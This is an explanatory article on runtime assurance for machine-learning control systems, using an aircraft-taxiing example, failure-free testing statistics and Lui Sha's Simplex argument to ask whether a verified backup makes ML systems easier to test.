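# Does a verified safe backup make a machine-learning system easier to test?

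## The paired system, its parts and the dispute about testing it

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe during operation when engineers cannot show in advance that its main control software will always behave safely. The main software stays in charge most of the time. Simpler parts monitor it and switch control to a backup when the machine gets close to danger. The backup usually performs worse, but engineers have verified it, meaning they have shown that it keeps the machine safe under stated assumptions.

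Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper that named it the Simplex architecture, and to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who in 2001 described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Their paper is about an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, which the standards body ASTM (2021) has since published in a new edition. The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

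Much of the current interest comes from machine learning (ML), which produces software by using many examples to adjust a program's internal numbers, rather than having a programmer write rules. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that this troubles aviation engineers because aviation rules require evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else, and nothing in a neural network's code traces back to what its designers intended. Pairing the network with a verified backup is meant to provide safety despite this problem. Engineers disagree about whether the backup also makes the system easier to test, and the US Department of Defense has published statements on both sides.

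### Four parts and one control cycle

A paired system has four parts: an ML component, a backup, an overseer and a switch. The ML component does the job well on average, but nobody can fully verify it. The backup is simpler and keeps the system safe. The overseer monitors the system and decides whether the ML component may act, and the switch passes control between the ML component and the backup accordingly. An ML component whose outputs take effect directly, with no overseer or backup, is a stand-alone system.

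Hobbs and colleagues place these parts inside an ordinary feedback loop, in which a controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine and sends it a command. On each pass, the ML component proposes a command, $u_{des}$. The overseer, switch and backup together use that proposal and the machine's current state, $x$, to produce the command that reaches the machine, $u_{act}$. If the proposal is safe, $u_{act} = u_{des}$. If it is not, the backup's command replaces it, though some designs slightly correct the proposal instead.

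Aircraft taxiing is a convenient example because several research groups have worked on it. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's TaxiNet, which has a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes images of 360 by 200 pixels and has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

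In a stand-alone aircraft a bad estimate leads straight to bad steering. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked on a paired version with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, a project of the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the design that Cofer presents, one control cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The camera takes an image while a GPS receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration, take their own readings.
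2. The network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and the conventional controller works out how to steer.
3. Conventional monitors estimate the cross-track error separately. One integrates GPS velocity, another finds the centreline in the image by edge and pattern detection, and another integrates acceleration. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence.
4. A program called the contingency manager checks where the aircraft is, and where it would come to rest if it braked, against safety limits. It then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.
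5. Under NORMAL the aircraft carries on under the network's guidance. Under HALT it brakes to a stop. Its position changes either way, and the cycle begins again.

Step 4 looks ahead because an aircraft needs room to stop. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. In its equations, the distance the aircraft moves sideways in each time step is its speed times the length of the time step times the sine of the heading error. With the nose 10 degrees off, the aircraft moves about 0.87 metres sideways every second. If the brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second each second, a figure chosen here only for illustration, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. At a constant heading, it would drift about 2.2 metres sideways over that distance, so an overseer that waits until the wheels are a metre from the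 edge would act too late.

From half the speed, the same stop takes a quarter of the distance, with about half a metre of drift. That is one of Cofer's reasons for having a SLOW command. The other is that slowing down allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some needless stops.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. The overseer must act before the system leaves the recoverable region, and checking this is harder than checking whether an accident has happened.

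Different groups use different names for the same parts. The table lists the main ones, including those in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

| Part | Hobbs and colleagues | Nagarajan and colleagues | Department of Defense | Taxiing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML component | primary controller | complex function | ML model | camera network |
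| Overseer | monitor | safety monitor | decision module | monitors, selector and the contingency manager's checks |
| Switch | included in the runtime assurance mechanism | RTA switch | included in the decision module | the means of carrying out NORMAL, SLOW or HALT |
| Backup | backup controller | recovery function | alternate model | braking to a stop |

The division into four parts is a simplification. The draft standard that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss also has an "input manager", which checks incoming data for consistency before the other protective parts use it. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) treats monitor and switch as one item and adds a "transition component", which brings the machine from whatever condition it was in when the unverified software failed to one in which the backup can take over. An aircraft that loses control in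 a steep bank might need this component, but it is hardly necessary for stopping a slow aircraft.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system, or part of it, under chosen conditions and comparing the result with a requirement. It is one way to verify a system, which means establishing that the system meets its requirements. Engineers can also verify small enough pieces of software by mathematical proof. Cofer's team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. In 2020, Cofer did not think such methods were dependable yet for the network.

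Validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. Hobbs and colleagues sum up verification as "Did we build the system right?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?" A test team might verify that the taxiing aircraft always stops within its limits, but find during validation that those limits make it useless at a busy airport.

The word also applies to models, and this use matters a good deal for backups. To validate a model is to find out how accurately it represents the real world for its intended purpose. A proof that braking keeps an aircraft on the runway relies on some model of the brakes, the tyres and the surface. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when a real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees that engineers derived from the model no longer hold. So a backup can be verified, in the full sense of the word, and still fail on ice. (ML developers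 also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples they hold back to check a network during training. That is a separate matter.)

### Safety and mission performance

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) distinguishes two objectives for a taxiing aircraft. The functional objective is to keep cross-track and heading error within set bounds, and the safety objective is to avoid running off the side of the runway. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, belongs with the functional objective, because an aircraft two metres off the line fails the requirement but is not in danger.

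Runtime assurance depends on this separation. The network is responsible for good tracking, and the overseer and backup for keeping the aircraft on the runway. An aircraft that brakes at every shadow can meet the safety requirement without completing its mission.

Cofer lists two safety requirements for the demonstration, and one is to minimise unnecessary stopping on the runway, presumably because a stationary aircraft would obstruct others. Halting keeps the aircraft from running off the runway's edge, but it is less obviously safe for the next aircraft to land. Anyone who claims that a paired system needs less testing therefore has to specify which requirement the tests are for.

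### Two meanings of "system of systems"

Critics of the idea that pairing saves effort often call the paired system a "system of systems". In systems engineering, the phrase usually applies only to systems whose members have independent operators and managers. In civil air traffic, for example, airlines, airports and control centres have their own staff, budgets and equipment. Each could carry on if another withdrew, and no single body decides when all of them upgrade. Such systems are hard to test partly because nobody can hold every member fixed during a test.

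The parts of one aircraft do not meet that definition. A single manufacturer can specify all four, freeze their versions and test them together, and a GPS monitor serves no purpose of its own once removed from the vehicle. A paired system therefore avoids the difficulties of divided management.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses "system of systems" more loosely, for a set of parts whose interactions add ways to fail. Its glossary has no entry for the term, but it defines emergent behaviour as coherent behaviour of the whole that people cannot readily predict from the behaviour of the components. The example given is a conversation over a delayed line, in which people all speak at once and then all fall silent.

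This looser sense does apply to a single vehicle. In Cofer's design, the vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates. An error in the vision monitor can therefore spread to the others. A tester who ran the inertial monitor alone from a correct starting position would miss this. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists worn or hidden centreline markings among the possible causes of drifting off the line. Such markings could also mislead the network and the vision monitor at the same time. These problems can arise whenever the parts share information, even if they aren't managed independently.

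### The two official statements

The hopeful statement comes from the Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned systems, dated 28 August 2018. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) quote it in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*. For the most demanding adaptive systems, the roadmap recommends a runtime architecture that confines the system to allowable, predictable and recoverable behaviour. The burden of analysis and testing would then be "shifted to a simpler, more deterministic run-time assurance mechanism".

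The Department of Defense's 2015 strategy contains almost the same sentence, with two differences. It called for a method that could "provably" constrain the system, and it presented that method as something researchers still had to develop. The 2018 text dropped "provably" and presented the method as something for developers to build in early. The 2015 strategy also explains the motive. The number of situations an autonomous system can encounter grows exponentially as conditions and interactions multiply, so nobody can test them all. In response to unease about fielding a system without exhaustive testing, the strategy says that ordinary software isn't tested exhaustively either.

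Within weeks, Haugh and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, raised doubts. They accepted that the mechanism might be simpler than preventing bad behaviour, but argued that any behaviour that design and training could not assure would need a monitor and a ready intervention. These would include cases where the system misreads its surroundings, which are difficult to detect. The fail-safe parts would also need verification and validation.

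The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for government test teams goes further. It warns that with runtime assurance, finding the causes of poor performance and verifying worst-case behaviour "may well be more difficult" than for a design that uses an ML model directly. Test teams still have to characterise the ML model, but they must also check the monitor, the switching, the alternate model and the interactions among them. This may require extra instruments and more complicated test designs. The guidebook does grant that runtime assurance has "obvious advantages" for robustness where it is feasible.

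Suppose a taxiing aircraft keeps stopping halfway to the runway, and the test team has to find the cause. The network may have misread the centreline, the GPS estimate may have drifted, the vision monitor may have picked up the wrong painted line, or the safety limit may be too tight. If the network ran without the backup system, the team would have fewer possible causes to check. This complaint does not contradict the roadmap, because it is about mission performance and the roadmap is about keeping the system's behaviour acceptable.

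The two statements conflict on worst-case behaviour. If the overseer and backup keep the aircraft within its limits whatever the network does, the test team can establish the worst case by examining those simpler parts. But if the worst case depends on how all the parts interact, the team has to examine the whole system, including the network. Neither statement comes with a comparison of test hours or costs. The roadmap's sentence describes a hoped-for result, and the guidebook's is a hedged professional judgment. Cofer, whose own design depends on the answer, listed as a potential problem whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are less complex to verify than the learned component.

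## How much testing a stand-alone ML system needs

The alternative to pairing an ML component with a verified backup is to test the component alone until the results justify trusting it. How long that takes depends mainly on how rare its failures must be, and can be calculated by hand.

### The failure-free test

Suppose a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft with no overseer or backup, and a failure means that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. If failures come at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of getting through $t$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The test team does not know $\lambda$ but wants to show that it is below some limit $p$. If the true rate were $p$ or worse, a clean test of $t$ hours would happen with probability $e^{-pt}$ at most. So the team makes the test long enough to bring that probability down to a small number $\alpha$,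 which is the risk it will accept of passing a system that fails too often:

$$e^{-pt} \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

The confidence level is $1-\alpha$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so the test takes about $3/p$ hours. At 99%, it takes about $4.6/p$ hours.

Software can have a failure rate even though the same input in the same internal state produces the same output. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the inputs the outside world supplies, some of which trigger a fault. If each input has a small probability $q$ of triggering a fault and $K$ inputs arrive every hour, the chance of failure within $t$ hours is $1-(1-q)^{Kt}$. That is very nearly $1-e^{-Kqt}$, the same exponential with $\lambda = Kq$.

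| Target failure rate, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | One system running day and night | 1,000 systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
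| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The bottom row comes from commercial aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the requirement unreasonable.

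Every row of the table is for a test with no failures, and a system that only just meets its target will probably fail at least once. A system whose true failure rate is exactly $p$ passes one time in 20. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate nearly 60 times lower than $p$.

Bloomfield and Rushby say the number of tests needed becomes "astronomical" once failures occur, which seems too strong for a single failure. One failure lengthens the test from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$ hours if nobody changes the system. But a developer who sees a network steer an aircraft off the runway will want to change the network, and the test then has to start again.

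### Two results from 1993

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that testers rarely had more than ten.

Testing also improves software, because developers fix each bug they find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment with six programs to estimate how long a program would take to reach the target this way. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the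 estimates for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

By their figures, a system that receives inputs less often needs much less testing. A flight controller takes in ten or more inputs every second and could fail on any of them. Software that handles one input a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. An ML component that gives occasional advice may therefore be testable to a standard that is unattainable for one that steers.

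Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test says about the future. They showed that an observer who starts with no other knowledge, and sees $t_0$ hours without failure, should put the chance of another $t$ clean hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. A 95% chance of running for a given period without failure requires a failure-free test 19 times as long. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* puts the feasible amount of testing for an aircraft system at about 10⁵ hours and the operating life at about 10⁹. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 10⁵ hours of failure-free testing gives about a one-in-10,000 chance of an operating life without failure.

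### Self-driving mileage in 2016 and 2026

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to cars, counting miles instead of hours. US traffic deaths were then running at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

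Injuries are more common than deaths, so for them 3.9 million miles without a failure would be enough. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' fatality rate really was 20% lower than human drivers', it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

Google's project became the company Waymo, and its mileage has now caught up with the 275 million. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a total of 271 million driverless miles in September. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million every quarter, so the remaining four million take about a week. Kalra and Paddock had called such distances impossible to drive before release, and Waymo reached them after release, by carrying passengers.

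RAND's calculation requires miles without a death, so the total mileage alone is not enough. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, which it puts at 55 fewer crashes. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. This category combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it whether any of Waymo's crashes were fatal.

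The evidence is strong for serious crashes as a whole. Waymo's vehicles had three in 271 million miles through the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so we can be 95% confident that their rate is below about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark is roughly 21, based on drivers in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the direction of the result, though it used less data and a broader measure. It found that Waymo robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

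If Waymo changed its driving software every quarter, no single version would accumulate more than about 50 million miles. Today's fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one frozen version. That target may also be too low. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might insist on self-driving cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought ten times was "nowhere near good enough". At 100 times, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a failure, which would take nearly 140 years at the present rate. These mileage figures are for complete vehicles, including any protective software they carry, so they show how quickly a fleet can gather evidence rather than how safe an unprotected network would be.

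### Why learned functions are harder to test

The formula applies only if the test hours resemble the hours of use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must draw their cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, and that trying the system haphazardly is no substitute. This is hard even with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

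A learned function adds to the problem because its errors cluster where it had few training examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and performs worse at a hospital with different patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to lower the overall error rate by favouring common cases over rare ones, so when rare cases become more common, the error rate rises. Running a taxiing network for 3,000 hours without error in dry California daylight therefore provides very little evidence of how it will perform on wet tarmac at dusk.

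Waymo's record also varies by city. The insurance institute's study found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The rates differ even though the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). A combined figure for the three cities would be a poor predictor of the crash rate in a fourth.

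Retraining also invalidates some of the earlier test hours, and there is no accepted rule for working out how many. When programmers fix a bug in conventional software, they can often confine the change to a few lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seemed to be a long failure-free run afterwards. Retraining can alter millions of a network's numbers together, so an engineer can't point to particular lines of code as the part that changed. The National Academies consider regular retraining necessary for systems in open surroundings, because such systems will keep encountering new kinds of object. Developers who follow that advice will therefore keep losing test hours.

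Software engineers normally have another measure of progress called coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have exercised. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes the strict version that civil aviation requires for its most critical software. Tests must use every entry to and exit from the code and produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision. Coverage is informative because somebody wrote each branch for a reason, so a branch that no test reaches points to an unchecked requirement or to code that no requirement calls for.

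The code that runs a typical image network is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated in each layer, so a single photograph of a runway may execute nearly all of it. But the network's learning is stored in its weights, and one run shows only what they do with that photograph. Some researchers count activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Goodloe considers this kind of coverage easy to achieve and "not very meaningful".

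Testers also need to know the correct output for each test input. Taxiing is a fairly easy case because they can compare the network's estimate of cross-track error with a surveyed position. They have no comparable measurement of whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

### How conventional software escapes the limit

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini mention in passing that the usual 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults. Engineers become confident that the software contains no serious fault by examining how it was made, not by measuring a failure rate that low. They trace each piece of code to a written requirement, review the design and sometimes prove parts of it correct.

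Rushby shows why that confidence is so valuable. Let $p_{nf}$ be the probability that the software has no fault, and let $f$ be the chance of failure in any one hour if it does have one. The probability of surviving $n$ hours is

$$P(n) = p_{nf} + (1-p_{nf})(1-f)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the hours add up, but the first does not depend on $n$. If engineers are 90% sure that the software is free of faults, it has at least a 90% chance of running for any length of time without failing. That is not enough, since one aircraft type in ten would have a fault, so testing has to address the remaining 10%. Rushby reports that, under the most pessimistic assumptions about that 10%, a test without failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test.

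A manufacturer can then proceed in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new system needs assurance for only about 10⁵ hours in its first year, because few copies are flying. With prior confidence in the design, 10⁴ hours of testing is enough. A first year without failures then supports the second year, when more aircraft are flying. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this kind of staging where it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it also needs prior confidence. His criticism would apply to a company that enlarged a fleet of ML-driven cars solely because the existing cars had driven without failures. Waymo (2026) says that its system also goes through a formal safety review before deployment.

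People disagree about how much prior confidence can be justified. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could be high. If a development method has succeeded in every one of $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds in the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 92% after ten successes. They also did not expect proofs to settle the matter, because a proof about software depends on a model of the real world, just as a proof about an aircraft's brakes does. They later helped to develop the theory behind the tenfold gain, but that theory takes the prior confidence as an input, so someone still has to judge whether a figure such as 90% or 95% is right.

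Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand an ML system as well as necessary. Developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experimenting on a large but limited set of examples, and its inner workings are too opaque for anyone to explain why it will be right on the next input. Developers also can't trace its code back to requirements, which was Cofer's concern.

There is also a simpler reason. The National Academies expect that ML perception systems "will never be perfect". If engineers already know that a network makes mistakes, and some of them could cause the failure in question, then $p_{nf}$ is close to zero and only the shrinking term is left. Understanding the network better would not help much unless engineers also removed the mistakes.

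### What proof, simulation and search can show

Mathematical proof is the most direct way to avoid the amount of testing shown in the table, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In the general form Goodloe describes, the engineer specifies a range of inputs $D$ and a property $\varphi$, and a program tries to prove that the network's output $f(x)$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $x$ in $D$. Some tools turn the network into a set of constraints and have a solver look for a violation. Others pass a whole set of inputs through the network, overestimating the set of possible values at each layer, and check that every output in the final set satisfies $\varphi$.

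Such tools need a property that someone can write down. This is possible for aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers have long built conventional systems and know what a correct manoeuvre looks like. For images, the property that researchers most often prove is local robustness. A network $N$ is robust around an image $x_0$ if no image within a small distance $\delta$ receives a different label:

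$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=N(x_0)$$

The proof covers one image and others that differ from it only slightly. The larger taxiing network's input images each have 72,000 pixels, and a photograph taken a second later may already differ too much for the proof to cover it. Robustness also doesn't mean that the original label was right.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) went further, at least for taxiing. Its method trains a second network to produce runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. Joining this generator to the steering network gives a combined network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse together with the aircraft's motion. This analysis guaranteed that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. A test team would want that guarantee,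 but it holds only for images the generator can produce, so it does not cover a snow-covered runway if the generator never produces one.

The National Academies judged in 2025 that formal methods covered only narrow kinds of disturbance and did not scale to large deep networks, so verification had to rely on testing. They also reported that networks had not got much above 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to deliberately altered images. That is far below the accuracy needed for a failure rate of even 10⁻³, although an aircraft on a runway will seldom encounter images designed to fool it.

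Simulation can supply many of the hours that testing requires. A company that could run 100,000 simulated aircraft at ten times real speed would complete the 3 billion hours in the bottom row of the table in about four months. The number of hours is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, at least for a developer with a great deal of computing power. The remaining obstacle is that the simulator may leave out things that cause failures in the real world. If a real aircraft meets such a danger once in every million hours, and the simulator omits it, no amount of simulation can show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data as one of the main causes of poor performance after deployment.

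Testers can also make simulation more efficient by searching for rare failures rather than waiting for them. In importance sampling, a standard method, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose low sun on worn markings occurs in one taxi run out of 100,000, and the network fails in half of those runs and in no others. Its true failure rate is 5 in a million runs, so ordinary testing would take about two million runs to find ten failures. If the tester sets the simulator to produce low sun and worn markings in every second run, about 250 of the first 1,000 runs will fail. Each of those failures counts as only 0.00002 of a failure, because the simulator has made the condition 50,000 times too common. Adding them up and dividing by 1,000 gives the same rate of 5 in a million, from 1,000 runs instead of two million.

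To do this the tester had to know about low sun and worn markings, and how often they occur together. If that frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. Automated search can find some bad combinations that nobody thought of, but only among the conditions that the simulator can vary. These methods are very good at showing that a network is unsafe, since one realistic failure is enough. When a search finds no failures, the conclusion that the network is safe is only as reliable as the simulator and the assumed frequencies. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing to supplement road driving, and still expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went into public use.

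### What is easier about a stand-alone system

A stand-alone system still has some advantages for a test team. The team has one thing to instrument and, as with the aircraft that kept stopping, fewer possible causes to check when a run goes badly. It mostly needs to record the camera images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's true position.

The aircraft also never passes from one controller to another in the middle of a turn, so the team doesn't need to test what happens when control changes at an awkward speed or angle. Throughout testing, the aircraft behaves as it will with passengers aboard. The team can use the same runs to measure how well it tracks the centreline and how often it comes near the edge, and no backup interrupts them by stopping the aircraft.

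The statistics are simpler too. The failure-free formula treats the system as a black box, so it doesn't require an assumption about whether the parts fail independently. If a representative test produces no failures, the bound applies to the whole system, including unanticipated interactions. The same calculation works for a paired system as a whole, but shortening the test by using separate results for the parts requires an argument about how those parts fail together.

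These advantages matter most when the target is modest. At 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, a developer with a few dozen vehicles can finish the test in weeks or months and repeat it after each major retraining. Thirty vehicles running around the clock would complete the 30,000 hours needed for 10⁻⁴ in about six weeks. For 10⁻⁶, the same fleet would need more than 11 years.

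## The argument that pairing reduces what must be tested

Supporters of pairing think engineers don't need to spend years testing a network to show how rarely it fails. If simpler parts keep the vehicle safe whatever the network does, engineers can verify those parts and leave the network's failure rate unknown. Lui Sha made this argument in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and a paper from September 2026 turned it into a theorem.

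### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Sha was responding to a disagreement about how to make complicated software reliable. One camp wanted several teams to write different versions of a program, because different teams are less likely to make the same mistake. The other wanted to spend the whole budget on one good version. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, calls the two camps "diversity" and "bullet-proof your basket".

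According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha assumed that more complex software is harder to make reliable, that developers find the first bugs quickly and the last few very slowly, and that every project has a limited budget, so effort spent on one part is not available for another.

Complexity here means the number of cases somebody has to check to verify the software. A part that engineers have already verified, and can reuse unchanged, adds nothing to it. Sha put the assumptions into one formula for the probability $R$ that software runs for a time $t$ without failing:

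$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E}$$

Here $C$ is the complexity, $E$ is the development effort and $k$ is a constant. The formula is the same exponential as in the failure-free test, with a failure rate of $\lambda = kC/E$. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Foo cites no measurements to support the formula. The formula is simple and fits the assumptions, except that when reliability is below about 14%, extra effort brings growing returns instead of shrinking ones. That hardly matters, because nobody would field a system that unreliable. The link between effort and failure rate also agrees with the arithmetic of failure-free testing, where demonstrating half the failure rate takes twice the hours. There is less reason to believe that the failure rate is exactly proportional to complexity.

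The University of Illinois' *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017), another lecture based on Sha's slides, applies the formula to a component that fails once every ten years on average. The table extends this example. The lecture gives both figures for the single component and the one-year figure for three versions. The other figures follow from the formula if the parts fail independently.

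| Design, with the same total effort | Chance of 1 year without failure | Chance of 15 years without failure |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Three versions and a majority vote, a third of the effort each | 0.833 | 0.0004 |
| One component and a backup a tenth as complex, half the effort each, with a perfect overseer at no cost | 0.996 | 0.754 |
| The same pair with an overseer a tenth as complex as the main component, a third of the effort each | 0.985 | 0.413 |
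| The same pair with an overseer as complex as the main component, a third of the effort each | 0.927 | 0.018 |

Three versions do worse than one because each team has only a third of the budget, which triples its version's failure rate. A simple backup needs much less effort to become reliable, so it is worth including even when the budget is fixed. The lecture's figure for the backup after 15 years is higher, at 0.89, because it is based on a full budget for the main component and another for the backup.

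The rows with an overseer are the most relevant to testing. Over one year, a paired system with a simple overseer keeps most of its advantage over a single component, but over 15 years it keeps only a little more than a third. If the overseer is as complex as the main component, the paired system is only slightly better than the component alone over one year and far worse over 15 years.

The formula's case against writing several versions is weaker than it looks in the table. Once a single version has more than about a 96% chance of completing its mission, dividing the budget among three versions helps. Suppose that chance is 99.9%. Each of three cheaper versions then fails about three times in 1,000 missions, but at least two fail on the same mission only about 27 times in a million, which is about 37 times less often than the single version fails. Safety engineers work with systems at least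 this reliable, so by the formula alone they should write three versions.

The better objection is that the versions may not fail independently. Foo notes that no method can ensure that they do, and that there is no reliable way to measure the effect if they don't. Engineers may, however, be able to prove that a simple backup works, which is a separate advantage that the formula leaves out.

### The premises

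Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. The fast program runs first, through a verified interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could even replace it.

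Vehicles are harder, because there is often no quick way to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to check something less. The overseer accepts a command of unknown quality as long as the vehicle would remain in a state from which the backup could take over. For a paired vehicle, the argument then has four premises:

1. The backup keeps the vehicle safe from every state in which it may have to take over.
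2. The overseer acts before the vehicle leaves the recoverable region.
3. The ML component has no way to bypass the overseer or to interfere with the other parts.
4. Verifying the backup, overseer and switch costs less than verifying the ML component.

The vehicle's safety depends only on the backup, whether the overseer switches to it in time, and whether anything can bypass the overseer. Pairing also saves work only if checking these three things takes less effort than testing the machine-learning system.

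A network can bypass its overseer even without a direct connection to the steering. In the sorting example from the University of Illinois lecture, the fast program has its own memory and limited processor time, so it can't corrupt the slow program or prevent it from running. The lecture's general rule is that critical parts may use less reliable parts but must not depend on them. An overseer that skipped its check whenever the network reported high confidence would break this rule, because a network that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

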